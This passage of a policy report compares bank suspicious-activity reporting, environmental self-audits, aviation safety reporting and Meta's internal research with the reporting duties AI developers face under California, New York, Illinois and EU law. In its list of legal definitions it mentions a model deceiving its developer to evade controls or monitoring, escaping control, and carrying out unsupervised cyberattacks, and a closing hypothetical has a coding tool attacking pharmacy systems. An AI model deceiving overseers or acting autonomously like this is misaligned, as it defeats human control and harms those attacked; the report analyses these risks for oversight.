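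Supervision was also weaker than it looked. In 2021 the bank told the OCC that it was monitoring payments made through Zelle, a service for sending money between individuals. Its monitoring scenarios were set to flag customers who received $10,000 or sent $9,000 within five days, but the bank capped personal Zelle activity at $10,000 in 30 days, so the scenarios could catch almost nothing. A duty to monitor removes the reward for ignorance only if examiners test claims like this one and the penalties exceed what a bank saves by neglecting it.

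### The boy who cried wolf

A bank that does worry about penalties can easily protect itself by reporting more. It is immune from claims by the customers it reports, and nobody fines it for a false alarm. Előd Takáts (2006) built the first formal model of this over-reporting in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*. He argues that a bank that reports everything as suspicious gives the police as little information as one that reports nothing.

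In the model, a bank can pay to monitor a transfer and learn whether it looks suspicious, though this signal is sometimes wrong. The bank then decides whether to report. The government sees only whether there is a report, not how worried the bank was, and chooses how hard to investigate. If it proves that an unreported transfer was laundering, it fines the bank. A bank that has monitored a transfer and found nothing alarming will still report it if

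chance that it is laundering × chance that the government finds out × fine > cost of reporting.

An example with invented numbers illustrates how the size of the fine changes what a bank does. Suppose one transfer in 100 is laundering and the signal is right 90 per cent of the time. Monitoring a transfer costs $3.60, filing a report costs $50, and the government uncovers one in ten of the laundering transfers that banks don't report.

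| Fine for each unreported laundering | What the bank does | Reports that involve laundering |
|---|---|---|
| Below $10,000 | Doesn't monitor, and pays the occasional fine | There are no reports |
| $10,000 to $446,000 | Monitors, and reports transfers that look suspicious | 1 in 12 |
| Above $446,000 | Reports everything | 1 in 100 |

In the bottom row, the police know no more about any transfer than they would with no reports. Takáts finds that they would also prosecute no more launderers, and that society would be worse off than with no fines because it would still pay for the monitoring and paperwork. He recommends moderate fines and perhaps a fee for each report, so that a false alarm costs the bank money. He also concludes that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will then investigate harder, which already makes the bank more likely to be fined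 for a case it didn't report.

Takáts doubts that punishing bad monitoring is so different from punishing missed cases, so a legislator who chose the first might not avoid this problem. The rules formally penalize banks for lacking proper procedures, but he says regulators judge those procedures by whether the bank caught the transactions that later proved suspicious.

TD Bank belongs in the top row, where penalties are too small to make monitoring worthwhile. For the bottom row, Takáts pointed to American figures showing that fines and reports had risen over a decade while prosecutions for money laundering fell. Other things may have caused that, and evidence from Italy counts against his view. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) studied banks' reports before and after official inspections. Inspected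 banks filed more reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. This suggests that tougher supervision can produce useful information as well as defensive filing, though the study looked at inspections rather than huge fines.

American institutions filed 4.8 million SARs in fiscal 2025 (about 13,000 a day), up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). FinCEN does not give the share that anyone used, but suspects in five FBI programs appeared in about 20,000 of the year's SARs, or fewer than one in 200. Other agencies use the reports too, so the share used is probably higher. Of the investigations that the IRS's criminal division opened, 11.7 per cent began with a bank's SAR or another filing under the Act, and 88.6 per cent had a main suspect who appeared in at least one filing.

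Investigators seem to use the reports more as an archive to search once they have a suspect than as an alarm. Government users ran more than 63.9 million searches in the year. Takáts assumed that a short report could not convey everything the bank knew, and weak reports do less harm when an investigator can search them by name. Such reports still expose innocent customers to suspicion, and the customers can't answer it because they never hear about it.

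### Fewer reports, or fewer penalties

American regulators have started to lighten the burden on banks. In October 2025 they said that banks need not document decisions not to file a SAR, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports*. Earlier guidance had encouraged this documentation, which gave banks a reason to file whenever filing was easier than explaining why they had not. Without it, a bank may have no record of why it did not file.

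In April 2026 FinCEN (2026) proposed a larger reform that would let banks move resources from low-risk customers to high-risk ones. Once a bank had properly set up its program, its regulators could take certain enforcement actions only over the most serious failures in running it. FinCEN also accepted that no bank can detect and report every illicit transaction, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements*. The Federal Reserve proposed similar rules in July. In late October Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) still described them as proposals and noted that enforcement against willful violations continued. In August, for instance, FinCEN fined the brokerage UBS Financial Services $125 million, its second penalty against the firm.

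The reform would address Takáts's problem, because banks would have less reason to report everything if they were punished less harshly for honest misses. It would also make it easier for a bank to get away with a program that does little in practice. TD Bank's failures were serious enough to count under almost any standard, but for years its regulators did not know how large they were.

### What would carry over to AI conversations

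Immunity would be the easiest part of the bank rules to copy. Congress could protect developers that report dangerous users in good faith and require independent tests of their monitoring. Examiners could also measure how many conversations a developer scans, as prosecutors did with TD Bank's transactions.

Outsiders would find it harder to tell whether a developer's scanning worked than whether a bank's did. A bank transfer has an amount, a date and named parties, so an outsider can see that the Zelle scenarios were useless. The warehouse man's question about sprinkler valves could also come from a building manager or a novelist, and a developer could scan every conversation with a classifier that almost never flags one. The law also treats bank records differently. Under a 1976 Supreme Court decision, customers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the records banks monitor, but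 a law forcing developers to search conversations for the police would face the same constitutional objections as compulsory scanning for child abuse images.

Money laundering is also a defined offense, and a bank examines transactions that someone has made or attempted, whereas a developer looking for future violence has to predict what a person will do. A rule that required reports on conversations with "no apparent lawful purpose" would cover much ordinary chat. The banking model suits some kinds of misuse, such as fraud, better than it suits violence. A customer who generates thousands of messages that appear to come from a bank's fraud department leaves a pattern much like a launderer's, and investigators can still use a report about him months later. A report about a planned shooting is useful only if somebody reads it in time. Thousands of weak reports a day would therefore do more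 harm in a system meant to prevent violence than they do in FinCEN's archive.

No American agency examines AI developers' misuse monitoring the way the OCC examines banks' monitoring. Without examiners, courts would mostly apply a duty to monitor after a disaster, when asking why the developer had missed one particular user. Developers would then face penalties for missed cases, the same incentive that leads banks to over-report in Takáts's model.

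Copying the secrecy rules would make it harder for victims to get evidence. Since 2010 FinCEN has told banks to keep confidential any document stating that they did not file a SAR, because if banks could say when they had not filed one, a refusal to answer would reveal that they had. Under an equivalent rule for AI, the Tumbler Ridge families might have obtained the shooter's conversations but not the records of OpenAI's decision not to call the police.

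## Environmental audits, aviation reports and Meta's research: do firms look less when findings are used against them?

Ramakrishnan and others expect companies to investigate less when plaintiffs and regulators can use the results against them. Researchers have tested this prediction most thoroughly on American factories, which since the 1990s have been able to receive more lenient treatment by checking themselves for environmental violations.

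### What a factory gets for auditing itself

In the early 1990s the brewer Coors spent about $1.5 million studying the air pollution from its Colorado brewery and found much more than anyone had expected. Colorado fined Coors $1.05 million. Other companies took this as a warning against measuring their own pollution and lobbied state legislatures for protection.

The states offered two kinds of protection, audit privilege and immunity. If a paint factory's audit finds a drum leaking solvent into the soil, audit privilege keeps the audit report out of court. Neighbors who sue over the leak cannot use the report, though they can still test the soil. Immunity spares the factory some or all of the state's penalties if it reports the leak and fixes it. By 2000, 21 states had passed some form of audit privilege, and some also granted immunity, according to Pfaff and Sanchirico's *Environmental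 Self-Auditing* (2000). Companies could already try to keep audits secret under older doctrines. *Encouraging Regulated Entities to Comply* (Knight, 2012) covers three of them: attorney-client privilege, protection for lawyers' work product, and a privilege for "self-critical analysis", which many federal courts refuse to recognize.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opposed the state laws because they hid information from the public and weakened enforcement. Its own Audit Policy, adopted in 1995, eliminates or reduces civil penalties for violations that a company finds in a documented self-audit, discloses, and corrects within 60 days (Stafford, *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?*, 2005). The policy does not offer secrecy.

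The reduction applies to the part of a penalty that reflects how serious the violation was. The EPA waives all of that part if the company found the violation through systematic checks, and 75 per cent if the company found it another way. The agency can still collect whatever the company saved by breaking the law. According to an EPA project report, the agency also promises under the policy not to start a criminal investigation of the violation.

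The policy excludes repeat violations and violations that caused serious harm. It also excludes anything the company found through monitoring that the law already required, so a factory gets credit only for violations it finds through voluntary monitoring.

### Inspections, immunity and privilege

In the policy's first years, more than 1,150 companies disclosed possible violations at over 5,400 facilities, according to NMFRC's *Looking for Trouble?*. But Stafford compared compliance with hazardous waste rules before and after the policy began and found no significant evidence of improvement.

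One reason may be that companies mostly disclosed fairly minor violations, as Pfaff and Sanchirico found in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004). *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* likewise found that companies tended to use the policy to disclose reporting violations rather than more serious emissions or permit violations. Reporting violations include missing paperwork, which a factory can find without looking very hard.

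Researchers disagree about whether pressure from inspectors makes companies disclose more. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel's *Coerced Confessions* (2008) found that companies were more likely to disclose violations under the Audit Policy when they had recently faced enforcement and when they had immunity for what they disclosed, according to the summary in Bright Law's *Self-policing regulation*. Stafford's *Should you turn yourself in?* also found that frequently inspected hazardous waste facilities were more likely to disclose. Facilities that disclosed were less likely to be inspected later, which gave them another reason to disclose.

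*Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment*, by contrast, found no evidence that inspections or enforcement increased the policy's use. It compared all 551 companies that used the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 that had not used it but had been caught breaking an environmental law. Inspections are a common way of catching violators, so the second group had probably been inspected more than ordinary companies. The comparison could easily hide a real effect, so the studies that found one are more convincing on this point.

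In a 1995 survey by the accounting firm Price Waterhouse, more than 90 per cent of companies that conducted audits likewise said that one reason was to find and fix violations before government inspectors found them. The threat of punishment can therefore encourage companies to look for problems, provided that someone else might find them first.

Guerrero and Innes's *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing* is the best attempt to separate the effects of privilege from those of immunity. It compares pollution and inspections across states with different laws. Privilege tended to reduce both, which Guerrero and Innes attribute to companies auditing more. Sweeping immunity raised both, apparently because companies that expected forgiveness took less care to prevent violations.

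The finding on audit privilege laws is the strongest statistical support for the idea that companies look less when others can use what they find. But Guerrero and Innes inferred the extra audits from the fall in pollution, and the states that passed these laws may have differed from other states in ways that also affected pollution.

Few researchers have been able to count audits, since private audits leave no public record. Evans, Liu and Stafford (2011) had better data from Michigan, where companies that want immunity tell the state before they start an audit. They found that factories with poor compliance records were less likely to audit. If that holds elsewhere, voluntary programs attract the companies that need them least. They also found that auditing had no significant long-term effect on compliance with hazardous waste rules.

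Toffel and Short (2011) are more optimistic. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, they found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. But according to a summary in strategy+business, an earlier version of the study found that self-policing was unlikely to help companies with a history of violations. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else*, Short said that such commitments improve compliance only under certain conditions. In related work, she and Toffel found that companies were more likely to keep their promises when regulators watched them closely.

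### Ten thousand aviation reports a month

Since 1976, pilots have had a protected way to report their own mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots and suspend their licenses, wanted to hear about near-collisions and misunderstood instructions. It realized that pilots would not trust it with such reports, so it asked NASA to receive them, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*.

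Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and climbs 1,000 feet too high. She sends a report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System within ten days. NASA removes her name and other identifying details before adding her account to a public database. If the FAA learns of the mistake from air traffic control, it can still find that she broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her license. This penalty waiver applies only if the mistake was inadvertent and the FAA had not found her in violation during the previous five years. It does not cover crimes, accidents, or conduct that shows she is not competent to fly. FAA rules also generally bar the agency from using the report itself as evidence against her, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime.

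NASA now receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total, according to the program's newsletter, *CALLBACK*. Most come from people who work in aviation, such as pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics. NASA does not verify the reports, as its *ASRS Database Online* page notes, so they are better for spotting new hazards than for counting how often something happens.

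These numbers show that many people will report their own mistakes to a system that offers limited immunity, but not how many would have reported without the immunity. Some pilots probably report because they fear a controller has already noticed their mistake, and filing a report is an easy way to protect themselves.

The program is also weak evidence about how hard firms look for problems, because a pilot who climbs too high usually already knows it. Flight data monitoring is a closer comparison with misuse monitoring. Airlines that take part analyze recordings from routine flights to find problems such as unstable landings, which the crew may not have reported. Under a separate rule, the FAA will not use data from an approved program to punish the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. An equivalent rule for AI would let a developer study its own missed flags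 without giving a regulator evidence to use against it. But victims could still sue, and AI developers currently have most reason to fear those suits.

### Meta rethinks its research

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is the best-documented case of a technology company deciding how much to learn about harm on its own services. In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* published internal research leaked by a former employee, Frances Haugen. In one study, 32 per cent of teenage girls reported that Instagram deepened their unhappiness at times when they already disliked their bodies.

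The next day, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, emailed his top executives to say he was considering whether to "change our approach to research and analytics around social issues". The email became public in 2026 through a lawsuit by New Mexico, and Digitpatrox's *Zuckerberg considered changing how Meta studies social issues*, a copy of a report by The Verge, quotes it. "Apple, for example, doesn't seem to study any of this stuff," Zuckerberg wrote, and he thought this had worked "surprisingly well" for Apple. He believed YouTube was deliberately ignoring its problems. He also complained that Meta attracted more criticism because reporting more child abuse images made it look as though it had more of them. Apple's low reporting numbers are consistent with part of his complaint.

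Zuckerberg had noticed that companies that look for problems can end up worse off than companies that don't. But the harms he described were bad press and leaks, and he did not mention lawsuits in the quoted passages. The subject line included "privileged and confidential", which suggests someone had thought about keeping the discussion out of court, though companies often add those words out of habit.

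Zuckerberg's executives did not agree to stop the research. Javier Olivan, then a vice president, called trying to understand these issues "the responsible thing to do", but suggested limiting research to areas with a clear link to Meta's products. Guy Rosen, another executive, listed options that ranged from centralizing the teams that studied sensitive topics to disbanding them and hiring outsiders when needed. The executives chose to centralize, which would give them more control over who could see the results. 9to5Mac reported that Zuckerberg had suggested doing less research, which goes further than what he said. A Meta spokesperson said the company was proud of its "transparent, industry-leading research".

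### Lawyers who told researchers to "remove" and "block"

The evidence about lawyers is from a later period. In October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams considered whether Meta could withhold four documents from the District of Columbia, which was suing the company over harm to teenagers. The documents were conversations from November 2022 to July 2023 in which Meta's researchers repeated advice from the company's lawyers. By then hundreds of related suits against social media companies were being combined in a California federal court.

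According to the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, lawyers in two of the four documents advised removing parts of research that showed Meta knew about teenagers' developmental vulnerability, because government investigators could use those parts. The third concerned lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health because of the litigation risk. The fourth was about a presentation researchers planned to give executives on teenagers' exposure to harmful content.

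Communications with lawyers are normally privileged, but the privilege does not cover advice that furthers a crime, a fraud or, under the D.C. precedents Williams applied, other serious misconduct. She found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought the advice to obscure its liability, and ordered it to hand over the documents. In a footnote, she stressed that she was not deciding whether Meta had acted on the advice. Meta called the conversations "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

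Other judges have been less receptive to the crime-fraud argument. In January 2026 a federal judge in California rejected it for certain documents about Meta's research on young users (Field, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*, 2026). In June a magistrate judge rejected it for messages in which lawyers had urged an employee to alter a slide deck, but ordered Meta to produce other versions of the deck (Daily Journal, *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL*, 2026). In July the D.C. Court of Appeals let Williams's order stand, finding no "clear and indisputable error" in it, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which had asked the court to reverse it. That standard is hard to meet, so the ruling does not mean the appeals judges would have decided the same way.

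These rulings disagree about secrecy but do not dispute that the lawyers intervened. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversaw the federal cases, took a simpler approach in August, saying that a lawyer's comments on ongoing research are business advice, which privilege does not protect. Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026) also reports that she would let a researcher describe what his study contained before a lawyer changed it, even if the lawyer's instructions stayed secret. If other courts agree, having a lawyer edit a study will give a company less protection, but a company that never starts a study will still have no earlier version for a researcher to describe.

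Former employees have made broader allegations. Sattizahn (2025), who had researched Meta's virtual reality products, said in written answers to the Senate that six of them gave Congress thousands of pages of documents. By his account in the *Washington Post*, a teenager told researchers that someone had sexually propositioned his ten-year-old brother in virtual reality, and Sattizahn's boss ordered Sattizahn to erase the recordings. Another former researcher, Savage (2025), wrote that Meta's legal department never let her do research with children under 13, even though the company was planning a product for 10- to 12-year-olds.

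Meta answered that privacy rules require companies to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent, according to *Meta suppressed children's safety research, four whistleblowers claim*, aggregoctt's copy of a TechCrunch report. That could explain the deleted recordings, but it explains Savage's experience less well, since researchers can ask parents for consent. Meta also said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022. Without a figure for earlier years, or for proposals that lawyers turned down, we can't tell from this whether research grew or shrank.

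Meta continued some research on teenagers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes a 2023 Instagram presentation, which reported that 56 per cent of the teenage users surveyed found it difficult to manage their time on social media. So the record does not establish that Meta's research shrank overall. It does show that lawyers tried to change or stop particular studies, and that legal risk was their stated reason in at least three of the four D.C. documents. The main reason for the 2021 reorganization was executives' worry about leaks.

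### What the research cost Meta in court

Meta's lawyers were right that the studies would be used against it. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered the company to pay $375 million for willfully violating the state's consumer protection law (Newsday, 2026). The jurors had seen many of Meta's internal reports and messages about child safety, and considered whether Zuckerberg and other executives had made statements that misled users (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

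In the federal case, state attorneys general quoted a 2019 Instagram study: "addiction is common on IG". They contrasted this with public denials, such as when Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told Congress he did not believe research suggested the company's products were addictive. Gonzalez Rogers sent the case to trial. On August 26, about a week after opening arguments, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The District of Columbia's attorney general, Brian Schwalb, said that Meta had called its products safe "when its own internal research confirmed the platforms were addictive and harmful" (News From The States). Meta (2026) presented the agreement as building on its longstanding efforts to support teenagers.

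The deception claims depended on a conflict between what Meta knew and what it told the public. Meta could have avoided that conflict either by not doing the research or by not making the denials. A company that expects such claims has a reason to be more careful about its public statements as well as its research.

Looking less would not have been a reliable defense either. The day after the New Mexico verdict, a Los Angeles jury found both Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become hooked on their services as a child, according to the ABA Journal (2026). YouTube was the company Zuckerberg thought had stayed out of trouble by ignoring problems.

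Still, a senior data analyst at Meta told a Tennessee jury in August that the company should not publish its user research, because the 2021 leak had shown that others would misinterpret it (Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*). This is an argument for keeping research private, not for doing less of it, and it matches what the executives decided in 2021.

### Choosing not to know in the laboratory

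Psychologists and economists have studied chosen ignorance more directly. In the best-known experiment, by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang (2007), one participant decided how much money he and a stranger would receive. In the basic version, he could take $6 and leave the stranger $1, or they could each get $5. Of the 19 people who faced this choice, 74 per cent chose the equal split.

In the second version, the participant could see that his own payment would be $6 or $5, but not what the stranger would get. The $6 option was equally likely to leave the stranger with $1 or $5, and the participant could find out which by clicking a button at no cost. Of the 32 participants, 44 per cent did not click. Among the 16 whose hidden payments were the same as in the basic version, only six chose the equal split. Dana and his colleagues called this "moral wiggle room", because not knowing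 let people act selfishly without feeling that they had chosen to hurt anyone.

Later experiments have confirmed the effect. Linh Vu and colleagues (2023) combined experiments with 6,531 participants in a meta-analysis and found that 40 per cent avoided information they could easily have obtained. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid the information than when they received it automatically.

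The result depends heavily on what happens if people do nothing. Zachary Grossman (2014) found that 45 per cent of participants stayed ignorant when they had to click to learn the truth. When they had to click either way, 25 per cent chose ignorance, and when they had to click to avoid learning, only 3 per cent did. If companies behave similarly, far more of them will fail to build a classifier than will switch one off. The test for willful blindness in *Global-Tech* would then mostly cover the rarer behavior, because it requires deliberate action to avoid the truth.

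But a choice over a few dollars shows very little about how a company would behave. The participants were protecting their opinion of themselves, and nobody could sue them. A company has lawyers who estimate what a finding might cost, and it may have a safety team whose jobs depend on finding problems. An experiment by Björn Bartling, Florian Engl and Roberto Weber (2014) came closer to liability by letting an observer punish the person who divided the money. Observers punished people who knowingly caused an unfair result more than those who had chosen not to find out. Jurors might be as lenient toward a company, but they would first hear its lawyers explain why it did not look.

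### What this evidence says about AI developers

The evidence is fairly strong that legal exposure affects what companies write down and whom they show it to. The evidence that it makes them look less is weaker. The D.C. documents and Guerrero and Innes's study of privilege laws both suggest that it does, but the documents concern a handful of studies at one company, and the privilege study relies on an inference about audits. The research on inspections shows that legal pressure can also lead companies to look more.

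When findings are used against them, AI developers may cut misuse monitoring less than Meta cut its research. A company can cancel a study of teenagers' mental health without immediately affecting its service, whereas a developer that switches off its classifiers soon has more fraudsters and spammers among its customers. But hardly anyone outside the company would notice smaller cuts, such as leaving a review team vacancy unfilled.

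There appears to be no comparable evidence for AI developers. The most visible change so far has been toward more reporting. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI relaxed its criteria for telling the police about users. That change concerned what the company does with flags, and does not show whether it scans more or less than before.

To test the claim, researchers would need each developer's figures for the share of conversations it scans, the scores at which it flags them, how many flags people read and how long it keeps the logs. They would also need the date of each change to compare monitoring before and after an event such as the first Tumbler Ridge suit in March 2026. Even then, a fall in flags might only mean that a better classifier was raising fewer false alarms. Internal messages about why a company changed a threshold would help, and lawsuits may eventually reveal some, as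 they did at Meta.

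## AI and platform laws in the United States and Europe: what starts the duty to report

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require AI developers to report serious incidents. In all three states the duty starts only when the developer learns of an incident, and most misuse does not count as one. European law goes further by requiring developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks from how people use those models, regardless of what the developers know about any one user.

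### "Discovering" and "reasonable belief"

The three state laws share a template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They apply to frontier developers, meaning companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Only large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, can be fined for failing to report.

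California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives a developer 15 days from "discovering the critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The law does not define "discovering". A developer could argue that it discovers an incident only when its investigators conclude that one has happened, so a slow investigation would postpone the deadline.

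New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, makes that argument much harder to make. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), a developer has 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it has occurred, or after learning "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that it has. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline and a duty to report only incidents that had definitely happened, but conceded this wording to legislators. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also gives developers 72 hours from learning such facts (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

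"Reasonable belief" is narrower than constructive knowledge. The developer must actually have learned the facts, and the law then holds it to the conclusion a reasonable company would draw from them. If an engineer sees that malware described in the news matches code in a customer's chat, her employer can't avoid reporting by refusing to connect the two. If nobody compares them, the developer has not learned the facts, and these laws, unlike the bank rules, don't require monitoring. They also leave open whether a developer has "learned" what its classifier found if nobody read the flag.

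### Most misuse is not an incident

All three laws define a critical safety incident in the same way. It can be any of these:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this causes death or injury.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

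Misuse by customers mostly comes under the third heading, which is very demanding. A single event must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, beyond what people can easily find elsewhere; escaped the control of its developer or user; or carried out, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

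The warehouse fire and the bank-message fraud in the earlier examples would not count. Neither would the Tumbler Ridge shooting, which killed or wounded fewer than 50 people. If a hacker uses a model to write malware but directs the attack himself, the attack probably falls outside the laws too, however much damage it does, because a human supervised it.

The harm must also have happened. If a developer catches a user preparing a nerve agent and bans him, it has no incident to report under the third heading. The 24-hour rule doesn't change this, since it applies to an incident that poses an imminent risk, not to a plan that might lead to one. So the states will learn little about the plots that good monitoring stops. But because these laws don't require developers to report a plot when they find one, they give developers little reason to avoid finding plots.

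### Published promises and Illinois's auditors

The state laws contain one duty that doesn't depend on what a developer knows about its users. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. In Illinois this duty starts in January 2028. Breaking the framework can cost the developer up to $1 million per violation in California. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and Illinois has the same limits.

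If a developer's framework promises to scan all requests for help with cyberattacks but the developer scans only 5 per cent of them, it has broken the law even if no attack follows. The easiest way to avoid this is to promise less. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards", so a developer could write that it uses "a range of monitoring methods", which would make violations very hard to catch. New York requires developers to describe their methods "in detail", which may reduce this problem.

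From January 2028, Illinois will also require an independent audit every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit and must assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. An auditor could discover that a developer monitors 5 per cent of requests rather than all of them, but would be judging it against the developer's own framework, not a minimum level of monitoring.

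The three laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests, but they don't stop a victim's lawyer from seeking the same information in a lawsuit. Unlike the rules for banks and for child abuse images, they also give no immunity for reporting in good faith. Illinois has no audit privilege to protect what auditors find. A factory that worried about its own audits could skip them. An AI developer in Illinois will have to be audited, although it can still limit what the auditor checks by making few commitments.

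### Articles 6 to 8 of the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers services that transmit or store what their users provide. Keller and Barata write in *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* that it keeps the main legal structures of a directive from 2000. Under article 6, a host is not liable for illegal material a user stores with it if the host has no actual knowledge of the material, or if it removes the material quickly once it knows. In a suit for damages, the host can also lose its protection if it knows facts that make the illegality apparent. Much like the American copyright safe harbor, this rule lets a host that never looks for illegal material keep its immunity.

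Article 7 removes one reason for hosts not to look for illegal material. *Platform Responsibility in the European Union* explains that European courts had distinguished between hosts that played a "neutral role" and those that played an "active role". A host could worry that searching would make it active. Under article 7, a host does not lose its immunity merely because it searches voluntarily, diligently and in good faith. This rule would have protected Prodigy, but it would not have protected YouTube over any clips that Jawed Karim found and the company left up.

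Article 8 prevents EU countries from imposing a general duty to monitor. A host is therefore protected from liability if it doesn't monitor, or if it monitors and acts on what it finds.

Another provision, article 18, requires hosts to tell the authorities promptly when they become aware of information that suggests a crime threatening someone's life or safety. Unlike the American state laws, it covers a single planned murder. But the duty starts with awareness, so it has the same weakness as the American duty to report child abuse images.

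These articles only partly fit chatbots. A user who uploads a file to a chatbot is storing it with the developer, but the chatbot's answer is not something the user has stored. The developer may be unable to claim immunity for that answer, for the same reason that Section 230 may not apply to it.

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA). In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect this to raise many questions for regulators. The category covers services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with its extra rules, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform*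 reported that chatbots too small to qualify could still come under the DSA if a company builds them into a service the Commission has already designated.

The designation depends on ChatGPT's size and function, and doesn't settle whether article 6 protects its answers. But it requires OpenAI to assess the systemic risks of its service at least once a year, including the spread of illegal content, and to reduce them. These duties apply whether or not OpenAI knows of any particular offender.

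### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closer to a duty to look for misuse. It places extra obligations on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, *Catastrophic Liability*, 2025), which is a tenth of the American threshold.

Article 55 requires these developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, including risks from the model's use. They must also keep track of serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". An incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly causes a death, serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The Act has no 50-person minimum and no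 exception for attacks that a human supervises.

These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking them since August 2, 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A separate 15-day reporting rule covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Most of the rules for those systems were due to take effect in August 2026, but the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

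A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets more exact deadlines for general-purpose models. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for serious harm to property. Each period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. The code also lists offensive hacking as a systemic risk that signatories must address, and suggests ways to find incidents, such as checking police and news reports. So under the AI Act, a developer must reduce the risk even if it is unaware of any incident, but the reporting deadline still starts only when it becomes aware of one.

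### One cyberattack under each law

Suppose it is March 2028 and the Illinois audits have begun. A user has spent three weeks getting a large American developer's coding tool to find flaws in the software that pharmacies use for payments. The developer scans only 5 per cent of its coding traffic for malware and misses him. On March 1 his attack wipes out records at thousands of pharmacies in America and Europe, causing $1.4 billion in damage but no injuries. On March 13 an engineer reads about the attack, searches the company's logs and finds the attacker's code. The company's investigators finish their report on March 31.

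If the user chose the targets and directed each step himself, the developer probably doesn't have to report the attack to any of the three states. If he told the tool to attack as many pharmacies as it could and then left it alone, the attack probably counts as a reportable incident. The deadline would then be March 16 in New York and Illinois. In California it would be March 28 if the engineer "discovered" the incident, or April 15 if only the investigators' conclusion counts as discovery. All of these deadlines resulted from the engineer's search of the logs. If the developer had kept no logs, it might never have learned enough to be required to report.

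| Law | Is the developer liable for missing the preparation? | When must it report the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | Only if it broke its own framework | Within 15 days of discovering it, if no human meaningfully supervised it |
| New York (RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) | Only if it broke its own framework | Within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief, on the same condition |
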